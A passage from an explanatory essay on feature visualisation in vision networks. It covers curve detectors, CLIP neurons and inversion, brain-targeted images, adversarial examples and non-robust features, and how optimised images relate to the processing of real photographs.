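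*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an overview published a few months before the detailed study, described how the network builds these detectors. Each one gets most of its input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, and each connection has a five-by-five grid of weights. When the earlier and later detectors share an orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve. The earlier detector raises the later one's response if it finds a short piece of curve at the right place along that line, and earlier detectors with the opposite orientation lower it. The pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the curve that each neuron detects. Olah and colleagues saw no sign that anything besides curves makes these neurons fire, although they could not explain many of the smaller weights.

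The group also tried to build the detectors without any training. In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah described a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reported that these artificial neurons responded to drawn curves of many radii and orientations in roughly the same way as the trained network. The algorithm the group had read from the weights is therefore sufficient to produce those responses. Because the comparison used drawings, it is weaker evidence about the unexplained responses to photographs.

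Part of the original claim needed correcting because the ten neurons left gaps in the range of orientations. Some neurons that respond to two curves at once partly filled these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders trained on the network's early layers found additional curve detectors in the gaps. The network therefore represents the missing orientations as patterns across several neurons, which a search of one neuron at a time could not have isolated.

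Together, these findings are strong evidence that the optimised pictures correctly showed what these neurons detect. The researchers chose curves because they were easy to study, so the findings can't be used to estimate how often such pictures are accurate. By Olah's count in the same talk, the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with much better coverage in the early layers. First impressions became less reliable even one layer further on. A neuron that looked like a detector of upward curves also responded at two other angles, which was puzzling until photographs showed that it responded to the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle.

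### Changing the network to test the description

If a unit does what its picture suggests, removing it should cause a particular kind of error. Olah gave an example from a later part of InceptionV1, where removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks led the network to misclassify animals facing right.

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, applied the same idea to sparse autoencoder features. He trained an autoencoder on the last layer before the output of ResNet-18, a convolutional network that he had fine-tuned on a small set of ImageNet categories. Activation maximisation on the feature most associated with golf balls returned round objects with a dimpled texture. To test what such features do, he changed the weights w_ij that connect each element j of that layer to each class i:

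w′_ij = w_ij · max(0, 1 − α|c_j|)

Here c_j is the feature's share in element j, and α sets the strength of the edit. Suppressing the main "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and had little effect on other categories. Flovik obtained similar results with a vision transformer.

This confirms that the feature matters to the decision, but not that its picture describes it correctly. He had selected the feature because it was strongly and consistently active for churches, so removing it would probably have hurt accuracy on churches whatever the picture looked like. A feature shared between categories gave a more informative result. The photographs that activated it most were of churches and of petrol pumps with a tower-like shape. Suppressing it reduced accuracy on petrol pumps but left churches almost unaffected, presumably because a church has other recognisable parts,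 such as stained glass. The edit also slightly raised accuracy on chainsaws, an effect people would not have expected from the pictures of towers.

### Neurons for words and pictures

CLIP, which OpenAI announced in 2021, consists of one network that turns pictures into vectors and another that does the same for text. Training moves a picture's vector closer to the vector of its caption and further from those of other captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons in the picture network that respond to the same subject in very different forms. The best known responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man.

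The researchers first noticed this neuron through real images that activated it, not through the optimised picture. They used both real images and optimised pictures to study the other neurons. For some of these, Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 images to measure how the subject matter changed with the strength of the response.

The behaviour of the whole network provided another check. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a post that accompanied the article, describes a neuron that responds both to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$". If CLIP combines the two, text placed on a picture should change its classification, and the researchers did get CLIP to label a dog as a piggy bank this way. Handwritten words in ordinary photographs often worked too. This is good evidence that CLIP mixes up written and pictured things, but weaker evidence about the particular neuron, since the text changes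 the activity of many neurons at once. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, proposed the attack after noticing that the model was using text to classify images, so the idea didn't start with a neuron.

Looking at neurons one at a time also missed some of what CLIP had learned. The researchers noticed that CLIP could often tell whether a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood, but they could not find a San Francisco neuron. They suspected that a combination of neurons encoded the information.

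### What inverting CLIP brings out

CLIP accepts any text, so a search can also start from a sentence. In *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) optimised pictures so that their vectors pointed in the same direction as a prompt's vector. They used penalties and random transformations like those already described, and increased the resolution in two steps during the search.

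Researchers produced 100 pictures from different starting points for each of ten prompts about status or profession, and had a second CLIP model classify each picture as showing a man or a woman.

| Prompt (shortened) | Pictures classified as a woman, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Successful university student | 2 |
| Person with a high-paying job | 4 |
| Person with a low-paying job | 3 |
| Thief, dangerous person, criminal | 4 |
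| Nurse | 100 |
| Kindergarten teacher | 100 |
| Midwife | 100 |
| Firefighter | 1 |
| Construction worker | 1 |
| Mechanic | 3 |

Kazemi and colleagues interpret the result for the student as gender bias. That result alone does not show that CLIP associates success with men, because the prompts about criminals and low pay gave nearly the same number. All four results look more like a general tendency to produce men when the prompt names no gender. The professions are better evidence of bias, since the same search gave opposite results for a nurse and a mechanic.

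The counts also exaggerate the size of any association because, as with the dumbbell's arm, a small advantage is enough to decide almost every search. A result of 98 men in 100 pictures shows the direction of the association but not its strength. The second CLIP model may have learned similar associations, so its classifications are not fully independent evidence, although it classified nearly all the pictures correctly when the prompt specified a gender.

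Kazemi and colleagues also found that harmless prompts, including the names of actors and singers, could produce sexual images. They tested this by repeating the search on models of the same design with different training data, then running the results through the safety checker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. For the five women, the checker flagged an average of 66% of the pictures from OpenAI's model, 37% from a model trained on a public collection called LAION-400M, and 17% from a model trained on the larger LAION-2B. For the four men, the averages were 14%, 11% and about 10%. Since the prompts and the search stayed the same, the differences must come largely from what the models had learned. Other researchers had already found explicit images in LAION-400M. Nobody outside OpenAI could inspect its model's training data, so the flagged pictures are only indirect evidence of what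 that data contained.

The prompt "A beautiful landscape" gave a more doubtful result. The checker flagged the pictures in three attempts, yet none of the 20 words closest to the prompt in CLIP's vector space was sexual or offensive. The words closest to the optimised picture included many insults unrelated to landscapes. The search may have found an odd match rather than an association that CLIP applies to photographs of landscapes.

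The clearest confirmation concerned word order. For "A big dog chasing a small kitten", the search returned a big kitten chasing a small dog, as if CLIP had not linked each adjective to its animal. Kazemi and colleagues compared this with work by Yamada and colleagues, who had found the same fault in 2022 without optimising any pictures. Given an image of a yellow lemon beside a purple aubergine, CLIP chose "purple" as the colour of the lemon, and shuffling the words of a caption hardly changed how well it matched the image.

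Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody normally uses CLIP to generate pictures in this way, and that what appears in an inversion may not appear in other uses. The lemon experiment deals with that objection for word order, but there is no comparable test for the results on gender.

### Pictures optimised for a brain

Neuroscientists have put optimised pictures to a more stringent test by checking whether they excite real neurons. They record how an animal's neurons respond to a large set of images, fit an artificial network that predicts the responses, optimise new pictures on that network, and show these to the animal. A picture that only exploited a quirk of the network would be unlikely to excite the animal's neurons.

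Three groups published experiments of this general kind in 2019, and two of them used gradients. Walker and colleagues, in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, fitted a network to the responses of thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice. The pictures they optimised for individual neurons excited those neurons more strongly than control images did, and contained more complex shapes than the striped patches that neuroscientists commonly regard as ideal for this area. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, used one layer of a trained network to predict responses in V4, an intermediate visual area, in macaques. Their optimised pictures pushed activity at the targeted sites beyond the levels natural images had produced.

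Ponce and colleagues, in *Evolving images for visual neurons*, used a genetic algorithm instead of gradients. They showed macaques pictures from an image generator, measured the firing of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, and recombined the generator codes of the pictures that produced the most firing. Some of the resulting pictures resembled animals or familiar people, while others fitted no obvious category. Because this method uses no model of the neuron, it cannot exploit a model's errors. However, it requires many repeated measurements, and the generator still limits what can appear.

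In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) extended the gradient method to functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) in people. fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen in voxels, small volumes of the brain that each contain a great many neurons. They used two hours of film clips to fit a linear model that predicted each voxel's response from about 78,000 features of Inception V3, an image classifier. They then added this model as a layer on top of the classifier, so gradients could pass from a predicted brain response back to the pixels.

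Researchers optimised pictures for five brain regions and showed them to two people. In each person, four of the five regions responded most to the pictures made for them. If all the pictures had been equally effective and the regions independent, a result at least this good would have occurred less than 1 per cent of the time in a given person. But neighbouring brain regions are not independent, and the differences for single regions were less consistent. They were statistically significant in three regions for one person and only in a face-selective region for the other.

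In a second experiment, the researchers averaged the predictions for four people and showed the resulting pictures to four others. Three regions responded significantly more to the pictures made for them, so the pictures probably did not depend on peculiarities of one person's data.

Both experiments used pictures optimised for the other regions as controls. The results therefore show that the pictures were selective, but not that they worked better than a good photograph of a face or a street. The method also favoured selectivity, because Shinkle and Lescroart subtracted the average of the five regions' weights before each search to focus it on what set a region apart. The picture can then omit something the region responds to strongly if the other regions respond to it too, as can happen when one maximises a class's probability instead of its score.

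Some pictures also suggested selective areas outside the known regions. The pictures for one patch of the posterior parietal lobe looked like scenes, which agrees with another group's report, recent at the time, of a scene-selective area there. The pictures for another patch looked like upright bodies, but Shinkle and Lescroart say this finding still needs to be tested in an experiment.

### Networks whose pictures stay illegible

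All these successes involve networks trained on varied images of the world, or brains that developed in it. Olah noted in his 2020 talk that networks trained to play Atari games by reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards, seemed to contain few features that people could recognise.

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues studied a network that had learned to play CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. They found recognisable features in the network for things such as coins and obstacles. To check these findings, they edited the weights to blind the network to particular hazards, and those hazards then caused more of its failures.

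Hilton and colleagues explained the contrast with Atari by what they called the diversity hypothesis, that recognisable features tend to form if, and only if, the training data are varied enough at the relevant level of abstraction. A network trained on the same few screens can succeed by memorising their details, whereas one trained on a constant supply of new levels has to recognise an obstacle wherever it appears. As evidence, they trained networks on different numbers of levels. Those trained on more levels performed better on new ones, and their features were easier to interpret. This is a correlation within one game, and it supports the "if" part of the hypothesis better than the "only if" part.

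Kazemi and colleagues compared CLIP models of the same design trained on 12 million, 15 million and 400 million captioned images, and only training on the largest collection gave good inversions. They tentatively attributed this to the amount of data. Larger collections usually also contain more variety, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of amount from that of variety.

Even a network with recognisable features does not always yield recognisable pictures. Hilton and colleagues had little success with gradient-based pictures in CoinRun and relied mainly on frames from the game. Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in CLIP models of every size, but struggled to make feature visualisation work on the largest ones and could not identify why. So when a search produces no legible picture, the search may have failed even though the network has learned recognisable features.

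## Why does an unconstrained search return what looks like noise?

There are three main explanations for the unrecognisable patterns that an unconstrained search returns: the network's architecture puts fine patterns into the gradient, the search moves far from anything in the training data, or the patterns carry real information that people do not use. Experiments support each explanation, but none fully explains the patterns.

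### Adversarial examples and fooling images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started from photographs that a network labelled correctly and looked for a small change that would produce a chosen wrong label. They minimised

c|r| + loss(x + r, l)

where x is the photograph, r the change, l the wrong label and c the weight given to keeping the change small. They called the results adversarial examples. For AlexNet, an early deep classifier, they turned a range of photographs into "ostriches" with changes that people could hardly see. Over 64 examples the average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. They reported how often networks made errors, but not the probabilities attached to the wrong labels.

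In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune started with the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise. They used the gradient of one class's softmax probability to adjust the picture until that probability reached 99.99 per cent. The results, which they called fooling images, were mostly unrecognisable. Researchers usually call the highest softmax probability the network's confidence, although it need not measure how likely the network is to be right.

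They also produced fooling images without gradients, using an evolutionary algorithm that makes random changes and keeps those that raise the probability. When the algorithm changed individual pixels, it reached 99 per cent for only 45 of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, and the median probability after 20,000 generations was 21.59 per cent. AlexNet therefore does not give a high probability to just any noise. When the algorithm instead changed small formulas that draw regular patterns, the median rose to 88.11 per cent after only 5,000 generations. Many of these pictures had recognisable features of their category. The "starfish" had the orange of the animal and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white.

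### Patterns from strides and pooling

*Feature Visualization* attributes much of the noise to strided convolution and pooling, though its authors did not fully understand the cause. A strided convolution moves its filter several pixels at a time. Suppose a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at each step. The filter then covers every second pixel twice and the pixels between them once. Backpropagation adds the contributions from all filter positions, so if every weight and every incoming derivative is 1, the gradient along a row is 2, 1, 2, 1. In two dimensions this becomes a checkerboard-like pattern of 4s, 2s and 1s, which has nothing to do with the picture or with what the network learned.

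Image generators often use the same operation, deconvolution, to enlarge pictures. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah argued in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (2016) that it produces checkerboard patterns very easily, and in the worst case by default.

Pooling shrinks a layer by summarising small blocks of values. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each block, so the backward pass sends the whole gradient to that value's position and zero to the others. Average-pooling divides the gradient equally across the block. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) compared the two in a ResNet and found that fine-grained patterns in the gradient increased at each max-pooling step. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling clearly reduced them. Because this experiment changed the suspected cause, it is better evidence than a checkerboard seen in an image.

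Architecture cannot be the whole explanation. The evolutionary algorithm never used an input gradient, so a checkerboard in the gradient cannot account for its fooling images. Szegedy and colleagues also found adversarial examples for networks with no convolution or pooling. Changes averaging 0.058 per pixel made one small network trained on handwritten digits misclassify every training image, while random noise of 0.1 caused no errors. Strides and pooling help determine what the pattern looks like, but they do not explain why the network responds to it so strongly.

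### Confidence far from the data

The linear car classifier gave a probability close to 1 at (20, 5), far from any car. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of deep networks does the same. These networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

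Their proof follows an input x as we multiply all its numbers by an ever larger factor α. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region its scores are exactly linear. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never re-enter it. The line must therefore reach a last region and stay there. From then on, the score of each class k is

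S_k = α(v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k and a_k are fixed for that region. The class with the steepest slope pulls further and further ahead, so its softmax probability approaches 1. This holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have identical weights in the last region.

The theorem does not directly cover pictures, because pixel values have a maximum, so Hein and colleagues tested networks on noise. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, multiplying random pixel values by about 8 was typically enough to raise its confidence to 99.9 per cent. When the researchers forced the values back into the valid range, the network's confidence stayed above 95 per cent for almost all the pictures. However, nearly nine tenths of the values in a typical picture would then have been at full brightness.

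They also trained a second network to give equal probability to every class when shown noise. During training, they searched near each noise picture for the version that produced the highest confidence, and taught the network to give equal probabilities there too. The table shows the average confidence of both networks.

| Input | Standard training | Trained on noise as well |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 0.949 | 0.948 |
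| CIFAR-100 photographs, of other categories | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Photographs of house numbers | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| Smoothed noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| Noise after a search for high confidence | 1.000 | 0.112 |
| Adversarial examples | 1.000 | 0.633 |

The extra training did not make the network less accurate on ordinary photographs, where its error rate was 8.44 per cent, compared with 8.87 for the old network. So the network did not need to be highly confident about noise to do its task. Standard training had left its response to noise unconstrained. The new network was also much less confident about photographs of house numbers, which neither network had trained on. But it was just as confident as the old one about the CIFAR-100 photographs, which look more like its training pictures, so the extra training lowered its confidence on only some unfamiliar inputs.

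Nguyen and colleagues had earlier retrained networks with fooling images as an extra category. On handwritten digits, evolution still found new fooling images after 15 rounds of retraining. On ImageNet, one round cut the network's median confidence in evolved images from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. The retrained network also labelled 64 per cent of a set of recognisable pictures as fooling images. Those pictures were drawn by the same kind of formula, so the network had partly learned the formulas' style.

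Extrapolation explains how an input unlike any photograph can get a very high probability. It does little to explain why the search finds fine-grained patterns, since the theorem applies in almost every direction. It also explains adversarial examples poorly, because they lie very close to real photographs.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed that networks are vulnerable to small changes in real inputs because they behave too much like linear functions. For example, suppose a linear score over the 3,072 numbers in a small colour picture has weights that are all either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each number by 0.03 in the direction of its weight raises the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.03, or about 0.92. Changing each number by the same amount in a random direction typically changes the score by only 0.017. Following the gradient is therefore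 55 times as effective as adding random noise of the same size, and the resulting change will also look like noise if the signs of the weights vary irregularly from pixel to pixel. This explains why small changes add up, but not why training would produce such weights.

### Predictive patterns that people do not use

Training may produce these weights because they improve accuracy. Suppose dogs and cats differ in two measurements. The first averages 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The second averages 0.1 for dogs and −0.1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the measurements are independent and normally distributed within each group, either one alone identifies 84 per cent of the animals, and the two together identify 92 per cent.

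The best classifier uses a score proportional to x₁ + 10x₂. Its gradient points mostly along x₂, because a small change in x₂ gives as much evidence as a large change in x₁. Reducing x₂ by 0.2 turns a typical dog's value into a typical cat's, while reducing x₁ by the same amount has little effect on the score.

Photographs could produce the same effect. Fine waves in them are much weaker than coarse ones, so if a fine pattern and a coarse one predicted a category equally well, the fine one would have the larger gradient. Fine detail can be predictive. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) discusses a demonstration by Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer that networks can learn to classify from only the high-frequency part of pictures.

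Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned this idea into a general account. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, they define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. A feature is useful if

E[y f(x)] ≥ ρ

for some positive ρ, where E is the average over the data. It is robustly useful if the average stays at or above some positive γ even when an adversary makes the worst permitted small change δ to each input:

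E[min_δ y f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

A non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second, as the second measurement of dogs and cats does. If networks rely on such features, an adversarial example may contain real evidence for the wrong class.

The experiment they designed to test this trains a network on photographs whose labels all look wrong to people:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on correctly labelled photographs.
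2. Choose a new label for each photograph, and use the gradient to make a small change that leads the classifier to give that label.
3. Store the changed photograph under the new label. A dog that still looks like a dog may now carry the label "cat".
4. Train a new network from scratch on these examples alone.
5. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

In one version, they picked the new labels at random, so a visible dog was no evidence for any label. In the other, they used a fixed rule that gave all dogs the same wrong label. A network that learned from the visible animals under this rule would get ordinary photographs systematically wrong.

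| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed photographs, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed photographs, labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the model trained under the fixed rule reached 43.7 per cent. It must have learned from the barely visible changes, because everything else in the training photographs pointed to the wrong answer. The test photographs were unmodified, so the same patterns must occur in ordinary pictures and help to predict their categories.

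### Were the patterns in the data or in the first network?

The online journal *Distill* published several replies, with the original team's answers. In one, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the changes contained faint traces of visible features. A linear classifier restricted to provably robust features and trained on the random-label version reached 23.5 per cent on CIFAR-10, well above chance. The total for CIFAR-10 was 63.3 per cent, not the 88 per cent Goh uses for comparison, which matches the result for Restricted ImageNet. Leakage may therefore account for a larger share of the accuracy than his comparison suggests. With the fixed rule, the same classifier reached only 6.81 per cent, below chance, so the 43.7 per cent is the sounder result.

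Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the changes to the pictures were needed. He trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10, had it label the training photographs, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these unmodified photographs and their wrong labels still reached 49.7 per cent accuracy on the ordinary test set. Wallace attributes this to distillation, in which one network learns from another's answers, because even wrong labels contain information about the network that produced them.

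In a more surprising version, he labelled pictures of clothes with the outputs of a network trained on handwritten digits, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these pictures and labels then correctly classified 91 per cent of real digits.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted that something like distillation was happening, but argued that it transferred useful features between the networks. If the first network mistakes a horse on grass for a frog because frogs often appear against green, the second network learns a real but unreliable regularity from that mistake. I find this persuasive for the fixed-rule experiment, because patterns specific to the first network would not have helped with unmodified photographs. But Wallace's result does show that accuracy after training on odd labels is not enough to identify the features responsible.

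In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that seem to contain no useful features. His search pushed one network towards the wrong label while keeping the gradients of ten similar networks pointed towards the right one. This was meant to exclude any change that would also move other networks towards the wrong label. Standard adversarial examples fooled a newly trained network in 52.1 per cent of cases, compared with 0.8 per cent for his. He then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with both kinds of example.

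| Adversarial examples used for training | Accuracy with correct labels | Accuracy with labels shifted by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, small limit on each pixel | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, same limit | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, limit on total size of change | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, same limit | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Networks trained on his examples learned the visible objects and attached the wrong names to them, as a person would. They learned almost nothing about the correct categories from the changes. Even with standard examples, the visible objects influenced the networks more than the hidden patterns did in one of the two settings, so which matters more depends on the size and type of change.

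Nakkiran also trained a network to tell nearly black pictures from nearly white ones, with one label in ten wrong. A simple rule could still classify the pictures correctly after changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. The network instead memorised the wrong labels, and changes of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost all test pictures. No subtle feature of the data can explain this vulnerability.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to rule out such bugs. They had claimed that useful non-robust features exist and account for at least part of the problem. They also saw support for this claim in Nakkiran's results, because the examples that failed to fool other networks were also useless for training them. Ilyas and colleagues had found the same relation across five architectures, where those that learned best from the mislabelled set were also fooled most often by the original adversarial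 examples.

One problem with the definition of a non-robust feature is that adding a useless, fragile signal to a useful, robust one can produce a feature that meets it, as Goh pointed out in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019). Ilyas and colleagues concede this but argue that such mixtures could not explain the fixed-rule result, because an adversary would flip only the useless part and leave the robust part attached to the wrong label.

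Later work has narrowed the claim. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that non-robust features are much less useful to networks trained by other methods, such as those that learn without labels, than they are in supervised classification. So a pattern can be predictive for one kind of training without being a generally useful description of the picture. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps both explanations, separating examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which it describes as blind spots of one particular set of weights.

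The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), doubts that adversarial patterns must be either meaningless errors or real features of the world. He compares them to lens flare in a photograph. The flare comes from the way light interacts with the lens, not from an object in front of the camera or a fault in the lens, and someone who understands that interaction can use the flare to work out where the sun was. An adversarial pattern might likewise arise from how a network processes pictures and still tell us something about them. To use it that way, we would need to know how the processing produces it.

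### Why robust networks give clearer pictures

A robust model learns to keep its answer when an adversary makes small changes to the input. Training minimises

E[max_δ L(x + δ, y)]

so at each step a search finds the change δ that increases the loss L most, and the weights then adjust to reduce the damage. Santurkar and colleagues showed in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) that simple gradient ascent on such a network can produce recognisable objects without a separate image generator. This also counts against the architectural explanation, because robust and ordinary networks can have the same strides and pooling.

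Ilyas and colleagues worked out what robust training does when each of two classes follows a normal distribution. For small enough changes, it learns the correct averages but overestimates the spread. Along a direction in which the true variance is v, it behaves as if the variance were

v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4)

where 1/λ grows as the permitted changes get larger. With 1/λ = 0.1, the variance of the first dog measurement goes from 1 to 1.19, while that of the second goes from 0.01 to 0.137, nearly 14 times its true value. The classifier now treats the second measurement as much less reliable than it is.

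| | Standard classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of the weights on x₁ and x₂ | 1 : 10 | 1 : 0.87 |
| Angle between the gradient and the line from the average cat to the average dog | 79° | 35° |
| Accuracy on unchanged animals | 92% | 86% |
| Accuracy after the worst change of length 0.1 | 76% | 83% |

Following a robust network's gradient from an image of a cat therefore makes the image look more like a dog. The robust network has given up some valid evidence because an adversary could easily alter it, but it hasn't discovered anything about dogs that the standard network missed. Ilyas and colleagues describe robust training as imposing a prior on what the network learns. They also conclude that if an ordinary network relies on non-robust features, a prior that removes them from feature visualisations hides part of what the network uses.

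In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas and Bordt (2023) offer a more favourable account. They treat realistic pictures as a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. They argue that a network's gradient looks meaningful if the network is less sensitive to changes that leave the surface than to changes along it. Smoothness alone is not enough, because smoothing a network equally in all directions would shrink its gradient without changing the gradient's direction.

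They also show that an ideal classifier, one that computes the true probabilities, has this property. Bayes' rule suggests why:

∂ log p(y|x)/∂x = ∂ log p(x|y)/∂x − ∂ log p(x)/∂x

If moving off the surface makes a picture equally implausible for every class, the two terms on the right cancel in that direction, leaving only the change along the surface that separates one class from another. On this view, a legible gradient could be a sign that the network is closer to the ideal and so has learned a better representation.

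The dog and cat example limits this conclusion. The standard classifier in that example is already ideal, yet its gradient points mostly along a measurement that barely varies, because that measurement does separate the classes. Whether robustness brings a network closer to the ideal therefore depends on how much information the fine details contain.

Srinivas and Bordt's experiments fit a mixed answer: moderate smoothing can remove sensitivity that serves no purpose, and stronger smoothing also removes useful evidence. Srinivas and Bordt found the same kind of robustness after adversarial training as after two methods that explicitly make a network smoother, directly penalising large gradients and smoothing with random noise. They distinguish weak robustness, a middle range that brings the network close to the ideal, and excessive robustness, and they report that the level affects both accuracy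 and how meaningful the gradients look. They measured meaningfulness by similarity to the gradients of image-generating models, which is a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for human judgement.

### Inputs that a network treats as equivalent

Activation maximisation pushes a unit to unusually high values, which might explain the noise. Feather and colleagues avoided such extreme responses in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). They recorded a network's activity at one layer for a natural picture or sound, then started from noise and adjusted the input until it produced nearly the same activity. They called the result a model metamer, after metamers, which are physically different lights that look the same colour to people.

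Metamers matched at late layers were often completely unrecognisable to people, although the network classified them like the originals. This happened in both vision and hearing networks, whether or not they were trained with labels. A search can therefore return noise without producing an unnaturally strong response. Late layers discard some of the information people need to recognise an object, so the search does not constrain that information.

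Other networks often failed to recognise the metamers too, and those they did recognise tended to be the ones people could recognise. This suggests that each network ignores some differences that other networks don't, beyond those the task requires it to ignore. Adversarial training made the metamers more recognisable to people, but did not remove the gap between the networks and human perception.

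Ilyas and colleagues had used a similar search for another purpose. They changed one photograph until it produced the same activity in the network's last layer before the output as a second, unrelated photograph. With a standard network, the result still tended to look like the first photograph. They then gave each result the second photograph's label and trained new networks on these images. The new networks were accurate on ordinary photographs, even when they had a different architecture, but had almost no robustness. A matched input can therefore look wrong to people and still contain patterns that another network can learn from, at least when that network trains on thousands of examples instead of judging a single unfamiliar one.

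### Searching at several resolutions at once

Fort and Whitaker, in *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025), claim that a search can avoid the noise without robust training or a separate generator. They used CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions, not to generate them. Kazemi and colleagues had raised the resolution in two steps during their CLIP searches. Fort and Whitaker instead build the picture as a sum of layers, from a single pixel stretched over the whole frame to a full 224 by 224 grid, and optimise all the layers together. They report natural-looking pictures of many subjects and styles, and conclude that networks trained only to judge pictures contain far more knowledge of how to make them than researchers had recognised.

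A small example shows why the method suppresses noise. Suppose an 8 by 8 pixel picture is the sum of four grids, with 1, 2, 4 and 8 cells per side, where each cell adds its value to every pixel it covers. In one step of ordinary gradient ascent, each cell moves in proportion to the sum of its pixels' gradients. If the gradient has the same small value everywhere, the four grids together move each pixel 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85 times as far as a search on pixels alone would. If the gradient alternates in sign from pixel to pixel, like a checkerboard, it cancels in every grid except the finest, and each pixel moves only as far as it would in a search on pixels alone.

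Like the rescaled waves in *Feature Visualization*, the layers only favour coarse changes over fine ones. This preference is a prior about pictures in general, and could account for smooth shading and a natural balance between coarse and fine detail. It contains no information about how particular objects look, so if a prompt brings out a recognisable object, its shape must come largely from CLIP. In that case, the coarse structure was already in the gradient, and the ordinary search hid it under fine patterns that raised the score faster.

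## Does a network process optimised images as it processes photographs?

InceptionV1 mostly does not process optimised class pictures as it processes photographs. Geirhos and colleagues fed the optimised pictures back into the network and compared the activity in each layer with the activity produced by photographs of the same class. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the two were no more similar than the activity produced by photographs of unrelated classes. This is a reason to trust the pictures less, but how much less depends on how much similarity we should have expected.

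### Comparing activity layer by layer

If an image optimised for the "cat" output shows the features the network uses to recognise cats in photographs, it should activate many of the same intermediate units as those photographs do, such as units that respond to paws. Geirhos and colleagues tested output units because each one has a label that defines what it should respond to, whereas what a hidden unit represents is open to interpretation.

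In each layer they measured three similarities: between two photographs of the same class (s_same), between photographs of two different classes (s_diff), and between an optimised picture and a photograph of its class (s_opt). Their measure was Spearman correlation, which ranks all the values in a layer from lowest to highest for each image and then compares the two rankings. They put the result on a common scale:

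score = (s_opt − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

A score of 1 means the optimised picture resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of something else does. For example, if photographs of the class had a correlation of 0.30 with one another, 0.20 with photographs of other things and 0.21 with the optimised picture, the score would be 0.1.

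The scores stayed near 0 through about the first two thirds of the network and then rose. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. The late rise is weak evidence of shared processing, because the search had adjusted each picture to excite its output, which required activity close to the output to change too. Two images can also produce similar late activity after being processed differently earlier in the network.

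### How much similarity should we expect?

Geirhos and colleagues claim that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. They base this general claim on one network, the standard visualisation method of 2017, and ten randomly chosen classes with ten pictures each. A full comparison was impractical because comparing all the photographs of different classes would alone have taken about 1,800 years of computing. They acknowledge that other networks might give different results, but *Probing the Probes* (2025), a study of directions in a network's activity that stand for human concepts, cites the finding as one about convolutional networks in general.

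The test also does not cover the curve detectors, because they are hidden units in an early layer. A poor score for the "cat" output is no reason to discard the separate evidence for the curve detectors' pictures.

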